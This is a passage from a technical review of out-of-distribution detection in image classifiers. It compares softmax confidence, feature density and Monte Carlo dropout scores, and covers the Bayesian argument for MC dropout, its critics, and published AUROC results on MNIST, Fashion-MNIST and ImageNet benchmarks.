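- Shared features: an OOD image and a familiar one produce the same features in the last hidden layer.

To separate the causes, Pearce and colleagues compared softmax entropy with a density score, which they computed by fitting a mixture of Gaussians to the training features and which flagged images whose features were rare under that mixture. Softmax entropy flags an image only if its features lie near a boundary between classes, whereas the density score can flag it anywhere outside the training clusters and so avoids the extrapolation problem. Neither score can separate two images with the same features. They therefore attributed the density score's improvement over entropy to extrapolation and ambiguity together, and whatever it still missed to shared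 features.

| Training data | AUROC, entropy | AUROC, density | Points lost to extrapolation and ambiguity | Points lost to shared features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 96.3% | 99.5% | 3.2 | 0.5 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 88.7% | 98.5% | 9.7 | 1.5 |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 90.9% | 93.2% | 2.3 | 6.8 |
| CIFAR-10 | 85.7% | 89.3% | 3.6 | 10.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.6% | 82.5% | 2.0 | 17.5 |
| Mean | 88.4% | 92.6% | 4.2 | 7.4 |

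The paper lists 0.7 for shared features on CIFAR-10. This must be a misprint for 10.7, because 100 minus 89.3 is 10.7, and only that value gives the printed mean of 7.4. The caption also names saturation as the dominant cause in these networks, but saturation accounts for 0.0 points on all five datasets. Both the numbers and the paper's main text point to shared features as the dominant cause.

The averages do not show how the datasets differ. Shared features caused more of the loss on SVHN, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, while extrapolation and ambiguity caused more on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST. The method also assumes that the fitted density is accurate. If it is not, some of the loss in the last column comes from the density model rather than the features. Pearce and colleagues reduced this risk by tuning the density model at length based on its OOD detection results, but this gave the density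 score help that the softmax did not have.

Hein and colleagues trained a CIFAR-10 network to have low confidence on noise images and on inputs close to them. Its AUROC against house numbers rose from 85% to 98%, but its AUROC against CIFAR-100, whose photographs are much more like CIFAR-10's, stayed at about 85%. This fits the idea that extrapolation and shared features are different problems, since lowering confidence in regions without training data did not help with images that look like the training data.

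Shared features can also make a network confuse images that look nothing alike. Pearce and colleagues trained a network on three Fashion-MNIST classes, including ankle boots. The network consistently represented handwritten digits with the features of ankle boots and classified them as boots with high confidence.

The losses almost disappeared in an EfficientNet, another image network, that was pretrained on ImageNet and then trained on one of five smaller datasets: satellite images, tissue samples, pets, flowers or bean leaves. Mean AUROC was 99.5% for entropy and 100.0% for density. Pearce and colleagues believe pretraining gave the network more varied features, and it may well have. But these datasets also differ greatly from one another, and the network was not a ResNet-18, so we cannot tell from this comparison how much of the gain came from pretraining.

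### Ambiguous digits

The benchmarks in the table contain few ambiguous images. *Deep Deterministic Uncertainty* (Mukhoti, Kirsch and colleagues, 2021) introduced Dirty-MNIST, which adds artificial digits with more than one plausible label and counts them as ID. With Fashion-MNIST as OOD data, the softmax entropies of familiar and unfamiliar images overlapped heavily. Pearce and colleagues cite AUROCs from this experiment of 84% for softmax entropy and 99.8% for feature density. In their own tests with ordinary MNIST digits, entropy scored around 94%, but they used a different network, so ambiguity may not explain the whole difference between 84% and 94%.

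Mukhoti and colleagues also showed the same confusion in active learning, where a model chooses which images a person should label next. When most of the available images were ambiguous digits, a classifier that chose images by softmax entropy never got much above 50% accuracy, because it kept choosing ambiguous digits, from which it could learn little. A classifier that chose by feature density reached 70% with 240 labelled images.

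Mukhoti and colleagues also raise a theoretical objection, using ensembles of separately trained networks. Suppose half the networks in an ensemble give an unfamiliar image probabilities of 95% and 5% for two classes, and the other half give it 5% and 95%. Each network is confident, but the ensemble's average is 50% and 50%. Now suppose every network gives an ambiguous digit 50% and 50%. The ensemble's average is the same for both images, but every network is more confident about the unfamiliar image, which wrongly suggests that it is more familiar than the digit. Mukhoti and colleagues prove more generally that if an ensemble's average predictions for two inputs have similar entropy, and the networks disagree more about one input, at least some of the networks will have lower entropy on that input.

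Pearce and colleagues accept that softmax confidence confuses ambiguity with unfamiliarity, but argue that how much this matters depends on the dataset. Most benchmarks have few ambiguous images, and practitioners can check this by looking at accuracy, since a classifier cannot be highly accurate on data full of them. They also expect a single network's entropy to rise on average for OOD inputs, even if it falls in some networks. This weakens the theoretical objection on clean data, where most familiar images have very low entropy and an unfamiliar image on which networks disagree will usually have higher entropy.

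The two groups disagree less than their wording suggests. Pearce and colleagues quote Mukhoti and colleagues as calling softmax entropy "inherently inappropriate" for epistemic uncertainty, but in a later version of their paper, Mukhoti and colleagues say only that it can be inconsistent. They accept that entropy works better on curated datasets, and point out that density also beat softmax confidence in the tests by Pearce and colleagues. The reply about accuracy is useful to people who work with clean digits, but offers little to those whose data are inherently ambiguous, as medical images often are.

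### Is a classifier's confidence the wrong thing to measure?

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* makes the broader objection that a classifier can learn to tell cats from dogs without learning what separates both from airplanes. Its confidence measures how strongly it favors a label, assuming one of its labels is right, whereas OOD detection is meant to determine whether the input came from the training distribution. The paper concludes that the whole approach is misconceived and that a better score cannot fix it.

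The paper finds both familiar inputs with low confidence and unfamiliar inputs with high confidence, as one would expect if the two quantities differ. Many ImageNet photographs show objects from several classes, and classifiers give them lower confidence even though they are plainly ID. When the ID test set contained only such photographs, AUROC against images of new classes was about 60%. Among unfamiliar inputs, pictures of striped textures received about the same confidence as ordinary ImageNet images, and detection was close to chance. A small network trained on cars and trucks classified many dogs as trucks, with nearly the same spread of confidence as for real trucks.

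One of the paper's examples is weaker evidence than it seems. A language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another was tested on SNLI, a collection based on image captions. MSP had an FPR95 of 95.6%, so it did not separate the SNLI pairs from familiar ones. However, SNLI uses the same three labels as the training data. Under OpenOOD's definition, its sentences are therefore a covariate shift and not OOD, and high confidence is justified when the model labels them correctly. The result on QNLI, which comes from a question-answering dataset, is better evidence. The paper's table puts FPR95 there at 83% to 88%, depending on the score used, although its text gives at least 92%.

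These cases show that confidence and membership of the training distribution are different things, but not that confidence is useless as a sign of membership. The paper itself says that MSP and other simple methods remain highly competitive on sophisticated benchmarks. Pearce and colleagues suggest this is because features that separate the known classes tend to respond weakly or unusually to other images. The argument is most convincing for classifiers with two or three classes, which need few features, and it weakens as the classes become more numerous and varied.

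The paper also claims to have found a limit that no score based on the features can pass. For each network, a linear classifier was trained to separate ID features from OOD features, using examples of both. Ordinary detectors have no OOD examples to train on, yet even this classifier made errors on hard datasets. The paper calls the remaining error irreducible. On new ImageNet-like classes, it was more than 5% even for the largest network, which had been pretrained on a huge collection of internet images.

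That word is too strong for a linear test. Suppose the familiar features lie at −1 and +1 on a line, and the unfamiliar ones at 0. No single cut separates them, but a score based on distance from the familiar clusters does so perfectly. Pearce and colleagues describe OOD features that lie between clusters in this way. Networks have hundreds of features, which makes linear separation much easier than on a line, so the measured error may be close to the true limit, but the test doesn't prove this. Earlier layers may also contain information that the last one has lost. Even so, the result agrees with Pearce and colleagues' split on the main point, that much of the error on harder image datasets comes from features that familiar and unfamiliar images share.

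The critique also applies to methods that measure epistemic uncertainty, including ensembles. Uncertainty about the correct weights shrinks as training data grows and would vanish with unlimited data, but a cat-and-dog classifier could still receive a picture of an airplane. The paper tested this on a single linear layer with three classes, and detection got worse as the training set grew. The argument assumes that enough familiar data will determine every weight. That is reasonable for one linear layer, but in a deep network, different weights could give the same outputs on all familiar inputs and different outputs on unfamiliar ones.

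## How does Monte Carlo dropout turn one network into an uncertainty estimate?

Monte Carlo dropout (MC dropout) uses dropout to produce many outputs for each input. Dropout is a training technique meant to reduce overfitting, a network's tendency to memorise accidental details of its training data. An input counts as unfamiliar if the average of its outputs is uncertain or if the outputs disagree.

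### Dropout in training and in testing

During training, a dropout layer draws a new mask for every example. The mask is a random list of zeros and ones, with one entry per unit. Each unit has a probability r, the dropout rate, of getting a zero, which removes its output for that step. The layer usually multiplies the remaining outputs by 1/(1 − r) to keep the average signal the same, so with a rate of 0.5 they double. The weight update uses the same mask. Because any unit may be missing, the network learns not to depend on one fixed combination of units.

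After training, the usual practice is to turn dropout off and run the whole network once. MSP comes from this single run. MC dropout proceeds differently:

1. Put the network in evaluation mode, but keep its dropout layers active.
2. Run the input through the network T times, with a new mask each time. Each run is a stochastic pass.
3. Apply the softmax in every pass and average the T sets of class probabilities.
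4. Compute a score from the average, from the spread between passes, or from both.

To see what the extra passes add, suppose a two-class network has two units in its last hidden layer and a dropout rate of 0.5. For input A, one unit adds 3 to the gap between the logits of class 1 and class 2, and the other subtracts 1. For input B, both units add 1. With dropout off, the gap is 2 for both inputs, so both have an MSP of 0.88. With dropout on, each pass uses one of four equally likely masks.

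| Units kept | Gap, A | Probability of class 1, A | Gap, B | Probability of class 1, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 4 | 0.982 | 4 | 0.982 |
| First only | 6 | 0.998 | 2 | 0.881 |
| Second only | −2 | 0.119 | 2 | 0.881 |
| Neither | 0 | 0.500 | 0 | 0.500 |
| Average | 2 | 0.650 | 2 | 0.811 |

The prediction for A depends on one strong unit that outweighs an opposing one, while B's two units both support its prediction. MC dropout therefore gives A lower confidence than B, whereas the single run gives them the same confidence. Averaging the logits before the softmax would remove this difference, because both inputs would have a gap of 2 and so an MSP of 0.88 again.

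A real layer has hundreds of units and too many possible masks to list, so the program draws T masks at random. "Monte Carlo" means estimating an average by random sampling.

### The Bayesian argument

Researchers had already averaged dropout passes to improve predictions. Gal and Ghahramani (2015), in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, argued that the passes also measure the network's uncertainty, because training with dropout approximates Bayesian inference.

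A limited training set D leaves many settings of the weights plausible. Bayesian inference starts from a prior distribution over the weights ω and updates it with the data, which gives the posterior distribution p(ω | D). To predict the label y of an input x, it averages the predictions of all possible weights, each weighted by its posterior probability:

p(y | x, D) = ∫ p(y | x, ω) p(ω | D) dω

Nobody can compute this integral exactly for a realistic network. Variational inference replaces the posterior with a simpler distribution q(ω) and adjusts q to match the posterior as closely as possible. It measures closeness with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two distributions are identical.

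Gal and Ghahramani chose a q from which one can sample by applying dropout. Each layer has a matrix M of learned weights, and q produces random weights

W = M · diag(z)

where each entry of z is 1 with probability 1 − r and 0 otherwise. A zero in z deletes all the weights that leave one unit, exactly as a dropout mask does. Training adjusts M, while the rate r stays fixed.

Fitting q to the posterior means minimising

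−∫ q(ω) log p(Y | X, ω) dω + KL(q(ω) ‖ p(ω))

where X and Y are the training inputs and labels and p(ω) is the prior. The left-hand term is large when networks drawn from q fit the labels badly. Estimating it with one random mask per example gives the ordinary dropout training loss. The KL term penalises q for straying from the prior. With a Gaussian prior, it is approximately a constant plus a multiple of the squared weights, which is weight decay, a standard penalty on large weights. Anyone who trains a classifier with dropout and suitable weight decay is therefore already minimising this objective approximately.

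The average over T passes then estimates the prediction under q:

∫ p(y | x, ω) q(ω) dω ≈ (1/T) × [p(y | x, ω₁) + … + p(y | x, ω_T)]

Extra passes make this estimate more precise, but they do not bring q any closer to the true posterior.

The derivation has several conditions. It applies to networks with dropout before every layer of weights. Gal and Ghahramani interpret dropout in only some layers as a mixture, with approximate Bayesian inference for those layers and a single best guess for the rest. They also need wide layers for their approximation of the KL term, and they treat each weight in q as having a tiny amount of Gaussian noise, too small to affect the computation. Finally, the weight decay λ for a classifier has to match the prior:

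λ = (1 − r) l² / (2N)

where N is the number of training examples and l, the length-scale, is a setting of the prior that limits how quickly the network's output is likely to vary. A practitioner who tunes λ for accuracy is implicitly choosing l.

Gal and Ghahramani derive the result for a deep Gaussian process, a layered probability distribution over functions, and note that it also holds for a neural network with a prior on its weights.

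Their experiments were mostly on regression, which means predicting a number. On ten standard datasets, MC dropout gave the true values a higher average log-likelihood than two other approximate Bayesian methods. The test examples came from random splits of the same datasets, so this is evidence about familiar inputs only. To test extrapolation, they trained networks on about 200 measurements of atmospheric carbon dioxide. Far beyond the training period, MC dropout's average prediction was as wrong as the prediction with dropout off, but the predictions from individual passes varied widely. How MC dropout behaves far from the data depends partly on the type of unit, since the spread kept growing with distance in a network of ReLU units but levelled off with tanh units, whose outputs are bounded.

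### Four scores and a worked example

For classification, Gal and Ghahramani suggest measuring uncertainty by entropy or by variation ratio, the share of passes that disagree with the most common prediction. Published detectors use several scores. Let pₜₖ be the probability of class k in pass t, and p̄ₖ its average over the T passes.

- MSP of the mean is the largest p̄ₖ.
- Predictive entropy is −(p̄₁ log p̄₁ + … + p̄ₙ log p̄ₙ).
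- Mutual information is predictive entropy minus the average entropy of the single passes, where the entropy of pass t is −(pₜ₁ log pₜ₁ + … + pₜₙ log pₜₙ).
- Variance for class k is the average of (pₜₖ − p̄ₖ)² over the passes. A detector can use the variance of the predicted class or the mean over all classes.

MSP is high for familiar inputs, but the other scores are low for them, so the signs of those scores have to be reversed before computing AUROC as defined earlier.

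The table gives the scores for a classifier with two classes, using natural logarithms and the variance of class 1.

| Outputs of the passes | MSP of the mean | Predictive entropy | Mutual information | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All (0.5, 0.5) | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0 | 0 |
| Half (1, 0), half (0, 1) | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.25 |
| Half (0.9, 0.1), half (0.6, 0.4) | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
| All (0.99, 0.01) | 0.99 | 0.06 | 0 | 0 |

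If the classes are the digits 4 and 9, the ambiguous pen stroke described earlier might produce the top row. The picture of a truck might produce the row below it, where each pass is certain but the passes disagree. Both images have the same MSP of the mean and the same predictive entropy. Mutual information is zero for the ambiguous digit and at its two-class maximum for the truck, so it distinguishes ambiguity from disagreement between passes.

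However, the passes may not disagree about the truck. If every pass returned (0.99, 0.01) for it, the truck would get the same scores as an easy digit. Every score is computed from the passes' outputs, so no score can reveal a confident error that all the passes share. Mutual information would also be zero if every pass returned (0.5, 0.5) for the truck, even though predictive entropy would be high.

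Each dropout mask leaves an ordinary ReLU network, so the theorem by Hein and colleagues applies to each pass separately. As an input is scaled up, the confidence of almost every pass approaches 1. MC dropout can still flag the input if the predicted class differs between passes, because their average is then uncertain, but if every pass predicts the same class, it fails just as MSP does.

Gal and Ghahramani showed that passes can disagree on a real image by gradually rotating a handwritten 1. They used LeNet, a small convolutional network, with a dropout rate of 0.5 before its last layer, and ran 100 passes at each of 12 angles. The network predicted 1 for the first five images, 5 for the next two and 7 for the last five. Near the changes of class, the logits of the competing digits overlapped, and the softmax outputs of individual passes covered almost the whole range from 0 to 1. They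 suggest getting the label from a person in such cases. The example illustrates the mechanism clearly, but it covers only one digit and gives no detection rate.

The scores have no absolute scale. Gal and Ghahramani point out that a standard deviation of 5 would be unusually high for a model whose standard deviations normally lie between 0.2 and 2, but low for one whose standard deviations lie between 10 and 15. They recommend comparing an input's uncertainty with the uncertainties for the training data, much as OOD detectors set their thresholds from in-distribution scores.

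### The dropout rate

MC dropout involves several choices, so two researchers who use the same network can get different scores. The most obvious choice is the dropout rate. At a rate of zero, all the passes are identical and mutual information is always zero. A high rate makes the passes vary more but can make the predictions worse.

When dropout acts only on the last hidden layer, there is a simple formula for the spread:

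variance of logit k = r/(1 − r) × sum of (wₖⱼ zⱼ)² over the units j

where zⱼ is the output of unit j with dropout off and wₖⱼ is its weight for class k. With fixed weights, raising the rate from 0.1 to 0.5 triples the standard deviation for every input. The inputs keep their order by logit variance, but the softmax does not respond evenly to larger spreads, so the order by predictive entropy or mutual information can change.

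Retraining at the new dropout rate complicates this because the weights adapt. In the carbon dioxide experiment, tanh networks with dropout rates of 0.1 and 0.2 had different spreads early in training but almost the same spread by the end.

Researchers often choose the dropout rate that gives the best accuracy. *Bayesian classification of astronomical spectra with class uncertainties* (2026) reports a search over dropout rates and weight decay in which rates between 8% and 18% gave the best accuracy, and its final model uses 12.5%. But accuracy measures performance on familiar inputs, and a different rate might rank unfamiliar ones better. Differences in notation can also cause mistakes. Gal and Ghahramani use p for the probability of keeping a unit, while other papers use it for the probability of dropping one, so reading a keep probability of 0.9 as a drop probability would remove nine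 units in ten instead of one.

### Which layers use dropout

Gal and Ghahramani's theory requires dropout before every weight layer, but many image networks, including the LeNet they tested, have it only near the end. They report that ordinary dropout after convolutional layers had given poor results in some networks, and that MC dropout with a mask before every weight layer worked much better in some cases. The astronomical classifier has a dropout layer after every batch normalisation layer.

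Last-layer dropout has a serious limitation for OOD detection because no number of passes can separate an unfamiliar image from a familiar one that produces the same features. The earlier layers compute the same features for an image in every pass, and only the final step varies, so the two images' outputs have the same distribution over the masks. Pearce and colleagues described this problem of shared features. Dropout in earlier layers changes the features themselves, so it could in principle distinguish the two images.

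Last-layer dropout is faster because the program can compute the features once and repeat only the last step, so even 100 passes add little computation. With dropout near the input, the program has to rerun almost the whole network for each pass.

### The number of passes

Gal and Ghahramani used 1,000 passes for their regression plots and found that ten gave a reasonable estimate. The random error in an average probability is the standard deviation between passes divided by the square root of the number of passes. If that standard deviation is 0.3, the error is about 0.09 with ten passes, 0.03 with 100 and 0.01 with 1,000. An error of 0.09 is enough to reverse the ranking of many pairs of inputs with similar scores, so AUROC can change with the seed even when the network and images stay the same.

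Using too few passes also makes the estimate of mutual information too low on average. Suppose half of all possible masks give an output of (1, 0) for some input and the other half give (0, 1), so the true value is 0.69. With one pass, the estimate is always zero. Two passes agree half the time, giving an estimate of zero, and otherwise give 0.69, so the average estimate is 0.35, half the true value. With ten passes, the estimate is zero only if all ten agree, which happens about 0.2% of the time.

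Gal and Ghahramani point out that the passes can run in parallel, which takes no longer than a single pass. *Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Neural Networks* (2022) replies that limited computing resources may make this impossible, so that MC dropout is clearly slower than a single prediction. Running the passes in parallel also doesn't reduce the total amount of computation.

### Training without dropout, and batch normalisation

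A network trained without dropout can still produce T different outputs if dropout is added at test time. But the Bayesian derivation no longer applies, because training never adjusted the weights to work under random masks. The spread of the outputs then measures how sensitive the network is to having units dropped. This may still differ between familiar and unfamiliar images, but there is no basis for treating it as an approximation of posterior uncertainty, and the average prediction may become less accurate. Gal and Ghahramani's claim that existing models can provide uncertainty estimates applies only to models trained with dropout.

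Batch normalisation can cause errors that are harder to notice. This common type of layer subtracts a mean from each unit's values and divides the result by a standard deviation. In training mode, it computes both from the current batch of images, while in evaluation mode it uses averages stored during training. Many software libraries have one command that puts the whole network in training mode, so using it to turn on dropout also makes batch normalisation use the current batch.

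This mistake can erase the difference that the detector needs to measure. Suppose a unit has a stored mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and a batch of OOD images gives it values around 11 with the same spread. In evaluation mode, a value of 12 stays at 12, far outside the normal range, but in training mode it becomes 1, which is within that range. Training mode also makes an image's score depend on the other images in its batch, and the test images may overwrite the stored averages. The safe procedure is to leave batch normalisation in evaluation mode and activate only the dropout layers.

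### The choice of score

Mutual information excludes ambiguity, so it should help most when many familiar images are ambiguous. On clean data, leaving out the uncertainty within each pass can lose useful evidence.

Pearce and colleagues found that OOD images tend to produce shorter feature vectors. In the two-unit example, suppose a weaker response halves both units' contributions for input B, so that the gaps in the four passes become 2, 1, 1 and 0. Predictive entropy rises from 0.48 to 0.60, which correctly makes the input look less familiar. Mutual information falls from 0.11 to 0.05, because the passes are now closer to an even split and therefore to each other, so a detector based on mutual information would rate the input as more familiar. The network is artificial and has dropout in only one layer, but it shows that the two scores can move in opposite directions for a typical kind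 of unfamiliar input.

Variation ratio has a more practical drawback, because with ten passes it can only take multiples of 0.1. Most familiar images will have a ratio of exactly zero, and so will any unfamiliar image on which all ten passes agree, so the score can't separate them. Readers can't reproduce a result for "MC dropout" unless the paper names the score, the dropout rate and the number of passes.

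### Does the spread shrink with more data?

Critics have disputed whether MC dropout is Bayesian at all. *Uncertainty Quantification for Deep Neural Networks* cites Osband, an early critic, for the claim that MC dropout cannot capture every type of uncertainty. One long-standing complaint is that a posterior should narrow as evidence accumulates, but the dropout rate is normally fixed in advance. *Randomized Prior Functions for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) gives a formal version of this complaint, a lemma that duplicating the whole training set leaves the dropout distribution unchanged. This is because training minimises an average loss, which stays the same when every example appears twice.

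The paper calls the lemma "somewhat contrived". Gal and Ghahramani's formula also requires the weight decay to halve when N doubles, so a careful user would change the training objective. This is only a partial answer, because weaker weight decay allows larger weights, which tend to widen the spread.

*Counterfactual Prediction with Deep Instrumental Variables Networks* (2016) gives its own derivation of dropout as variational inference and similarly warns that the dropout probability effectively fixes the uncertainty in advance. It suggests learning that probability instead.

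Gal, Hron and Kendall (2017), in *Concrete Dropout*, developed a method for learning the dropout rate. They accept that with a fixed rate, a network can reduce its epistemic uncertainty only by shrinking its weights, which is limited by the need to fit the data. Their method replaces the on-or-off masks with values that vary smoothly between 0 and 1, so that training can adjust the rate along with the weights. On artificial data from a noisy straight line, the learned rates fell from nearly 0.5 with ten data points to between 0.2 and 0.4 with 10,000, and the epistemic uncertainty fell too. This is a convincing reply for networks that learn their rates, but the standard baseline keeps its rate fixed.

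The objection matters less for OOD detection than for applications that need the size of the uncertainty to be correct. If the spread is too wide by the same factor for every input, ranking the inputs by spread still gives the same order. The lemma also covers only duplication of the entire dataset. Duplicating part of it would change the average loss and therefore the weights, so the lemma does not prove that MC dropout ignores where the training data are dense or sparse.

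### The mathematics of q

*Variational Bayesian dropout* (Hron, Matthews and Ghahramani, 2018) identified a flaw in the objective. A Gaussian prior gives zero probability to any single exact value, just as a random person has zero probability of being exactly 1.7 metres tall. Under q, however, a weight has probability r of being exactly zero. The KL divergence is undefined when q gives positive probability to something that has zero probability under the prior, so strictly speaking the objective cannot be minimised.

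Gal and Ghahramani avoided this by adding tiny Gaussian noise to the weights, and Gal later proposed restricting the weights to a finite grid of values. Hron and colleagues proved that both remedies lead to the same limiting objective, after subtracting a constant that grows without bound but does not depend on the learned weights. This limit has the same gradients as the objective Gal and Ghahramani used, so training would produce the same network. Hron and colleagues leave open whether minimising it gives a good approximation of the posterior. Their second criticism, that the prior is not a valid probability distribution, applies to a variant that uses Gaussian noise instead of on-or-off masks. Neither criticism changes the output of any pass, so neither affects how standard MC dropout ranks inputs.

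Le Folgoc, Baltatzis and colleagues (2021) criticize the method more broadly in *Is MC Dropout Bayesian?*, calling it "essentially non-Bayesian". They fitted a curve made of ten basis functions, for which the exact posterior is known. Dropout allows 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations of kept and deleted weights, and none of them matched the true curve. MC dropout therefore gave the true curve zero probability, and its KL divergence from the exact posterior was infinite, compared with 0.8 to 4.2 for Gaussian approximations.

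A method may assign zero probability to the true weights and still make good predictions. Any method that averages a finite number of networks, including a deep ensemble, will almost certainly miss the exact true weights and so fail the same test.

Le Folgoc and colleagues' objection to where the 1,024 points lie is more damaging. Training chooses one full set of weights, and the other points are copies of it with some weights set to zero. Gal and Ghahramani described the many peaks of q as a feature of the approximation, but Le Folgoc and colleagues show that q has these peaks even when the true posterior has only one. They prefer to treat dropout as a change to the model, with a prior that favours weights of zero and masks that are not learned from the data. In his doctoral thesis, *Uncertainty in Deep Learning*, Gal also interprets dropout using a "spike and slab" prior, which puts extra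 probability on exactly zero, so the two sides disagree less on this point than the critique's title suggests.

This objection matters for ranking inputs by uncertainty. If the deletions are unrelated to what the data leave uncertain, disagreement between passes measures how much a prediction depends on particular units rather than how many different explanations fit the training data. Predictions on unfamiliar inputs may well depend more on particular units, but the Bayesian argument does not guarantee it. Le Folgoc and colleagues tested how well q fits known distributions, but did not test how well it separates familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones.

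In a network with one hidden layer of ReLU units and dropout only on those units, the spread can be proved to be too small for some unfamiliar inputs. Each unit's output is zero on one side of a boundary and rises linearly on the other, so its square is convex, meaning that its graph never rises above the straight line between two of its points. By the formula given earlier, the variance of a logit is a weighted sum of such squares, so it is convex too. Halfway between two training images, the variance therefore cannot exceed the average of the variances at those images, however empty the region between them is. Predictive entropy can still be high there if the midpoint lies near a boundary between classes, but the entropy of a single softmax output would usually be high too. The proof does not extend to deeper networks, where only tests on real data can show whether the spread is larger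 for unfamiliar inputs.

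## Does Monte Carlo dropout detect unfamiliar inputs better than softmax confidence?

In most direct comparisons, MC dropout does at least as well as MSP, and often slightly better, if its score uses the average output of the passes. Scores that measure only disagreement between passes, such as mutual information, are less reliable and produce both the largest gains and the worst failures. Some of the published improvement comes from other changes, such as switching from MSP to entropy or using a more accurate network.

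### Eleven levels of difficulty

Galil and colleagues compared the two baselines on a large collection of ImageNet classifiers, using OOD images from ImageNet-21k. They removed the 1,000 classes the classifiers were trained on, along with broader and narrower versions of them. For example, they removed "bear" because "brown bear" is a training class. They also removed objects that usually appear in the same picture as one from a training class, such as a pool table with a pool ball. They used 200 images from each remaining class, 150 to measure its difficulty and 50 for the test.

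A class is difficult if the detector gives its images high confidence. The procedure has four steps:

1. Sort the classes by the average confidence of their 150 images.
2. Slide a window of 1,000 classes along the sorted list, so that each position gives a group of similar difficulty.
3. Take the groups at the 0th, 10th, 20th and so on up to the 100th percentile. These are levels 0 to 10, and level 5 has median difficulty.
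4. At each level, compute the AUROC for separating the test images from ImageNet's own validation images.

Galil and colleagues repeated this for every combination of classifier and score, so level 7 for MC dropout may contain different classes from level 7 for MSP. They wanted to avoid a bias in ImageNet-O, an earlier test set whose creators chose images that a ResNet-50 failed to detect using MSP. Every other network they tested did better than ResNet-50 on those images, and a new score would have the same unfair advantage over MSP.

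The drawback is that the two scores are no longer tested on the same images. Suppose MSP has an AUROC of 95% on one class and 60% on another, and a second score has the reverse. Their results at each level would be identical, although each does poorly on a different class. An operator who expects a particular kind of unfamiliar image can't tell from such results which score to use.

The hardest level allows a stronger conclusion. If score A does better on its own hardest group than score B does on B's hardest group, A must also do better than B on B's hardest group, because no group is harder for A than A's own hardest group. Galil and colleagues make this argument for two networks, and it also applies to two scores. The argument depends on average confidence being an exact measure of difficulty, which is only approximately true.

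### How much of the gain comes from entropy

For MC dropout, Galil and colleagues averaged 30 passes and scored each input by its predictive entropy. This generally improved on MSP, but the gain shrank as difficulty rose. MobileNets, a family of small image networks, gained more at the easy levels, while vision transformers gained more at the hard ones. The paper shows these results as box plots and doesn't give a number for the typical gain.

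In this comparison, MC dropout both adds repeated passes and replaces MSP with entropy. To separate these effects, Galil and colleagues also tested the entropy of a single pass with dropout off. Entropy alone improved on MSP for the median network at every level except 7, 8 and 9. MC dropout improved only slightly on entropy alone at most levels, again mainly the easier ones, although a few networks gained or lost a lot.

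Entropy can help without extra forward passes because, unlike MSP, it uses the probabilities of all the classes. Suppose a classifier gives its top class, a dog breed, 50% for each of two images. The other 50% goes to one similar breed for the first image and is spread evenly over 100 unrelated classes for the second. Both images have the same MSP, but the entropy is 0.69 for the first and about 3.0 for the second. An ordinary photograph of a dog is more likely to produce the first pattern, so entropy correctly ranks the first image as more familiar.

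A large vision transformer, ViT-L/32-384, outperformed every other network in the study on every score. It did best with the maximum logit, which needs only one run per image and improved its detection by 10.6% over MSP. Switching from MSP to the maximum logit worsened detection for most other networks, so the maximum logit is not a general replacement for MSP or MC dropout.

### When the choice of score reverses the result

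Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues (2019), in *Out-of-distribution Detection in Classifiers via Generation*, compared MSP, MC dropout and mutual information on small greyscale images. They label one column of results "MC-Dropout" without naming the score or the number of passes. The results in that column stay close to those for MSP even where mutual information fails badly, which suggests that the unnamed score is based on the average output.

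The table shows some of their AUROCs. The "sphere" images are random points as far from the origin as the most distant training image, so their pixel values can fall outside the normal range.

| Training data | OOD data | MSP | MC dropout | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST digits | Handwritten letters | 93.6% | 94.6% | 95.0% |
| MNIST digits | Fashion-MNIST clothing | 99.5% | 99.4% | 90.8% |
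| MNIST digits | Omniglot characters | 100.0% | 100.0% | 84.5% |
| MNIST digits | Gaussian noise | 100.0% | 100.0% | 17.2% |
| Fashion-MNIST clothing | MNIST digits | 70.6% | 82.2% | 93.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST clothing | Handwritten letters | 62.3% | 73.4% | 84.2% |
| Fashion-MNIST clothing | Gaussian noise | 80.0% | 82.1% | 92.5% |
| Fashion-MNIST clothing | Sphere | 48.4% | 88.2% | 99.6% |

For the network trained on clothing, mutual information was the best of the three on all seven OOD datasets. With MNIST digits as OOD data, it cut FPR95 from 84.5% to 19.4%. For the network trained on digits, mutual information was worse than MSP on six of seven datasets. A researcher who tested only one of these networks could report that mutual information is much better or much worse than MSP, depending on which one they chose.

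### Why mutual information can do worse than guessing

An AUROC of 17.2% means that a random digit scored as more familiar than a random noise image only about 17% of the time. The mutual information threshold that accepted 95% of digits also accepted every noise image.

This can happen because mutual information is zero whenever all the passes are uncertain in the same way, for instance if each gives every digit a probability of 10% for a noise image. For a slightly untidy 4, half the passes might give 99% to "4" and 1% to "9", and the other half 90% and 10%. The predictive entropy is then 0.21 and the average entropy of the passes is 0.19, which leaves a mutual information of 0.02. This is higher than the noise image's zero, so mutual information ranks the untidy 4 as less familiar than the noise.

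This is the most likely explanation for Vernekar and colleagues' result. MSP perfectly separated the same noise from digits, so the network must have been less confident on noise. If the average output was also uncertain, mutual information could be low only if the individual dropout passes gave similar, uncertain outputs.

Reversing the sign of the score would raise the AUROC on Gaussian noise to 82.8% but lower it on clothing from 90.8% to 9.2%.

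The sphere images gave the opposite result. The network trained on clothing was about as confident on them as on real clothing, so the AUROC of MSP was close to 50%. Mutual information separated the two groups almost perfectly, so the predictions for the spheres must have differed strongly between passes. In theory, this is how MC dropout should work, because many passes can show uncertainty that a single pass misses.

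Predictive entropy can respond in both cases, so it is a safer choice when nobody knows what the unfamiliar inputs will look like. The full results of Vernekar and colleagues support using an averaged score. In 30 comparisons, including some with networks trained on only five of the ten classes, MC dropout was never more than 0.2 points worse than MSP, while mutual information was worse than MSP in 13.

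### Ambiguous training data

Mutual information may have done so well on the clothing network because it leaves out ambiguity between classes. Several Fashion-MNIST classes, such as shirts, T-shirts and pullovers, look alike in small greyscale pictures, so MSP will be low for many familiar images.

The networks' accuracies fit this explanation if, as Pearce and colleagues suggest, high accuracy indicates few ambiguous images. The next table shows each network's published AUROCs averaged over all the OOD datasets.

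| Training data | Accuracy | MSP | MC dropout | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fashion-MNIST | 91.9% | 70.2% | 82.6% | 92.5% |
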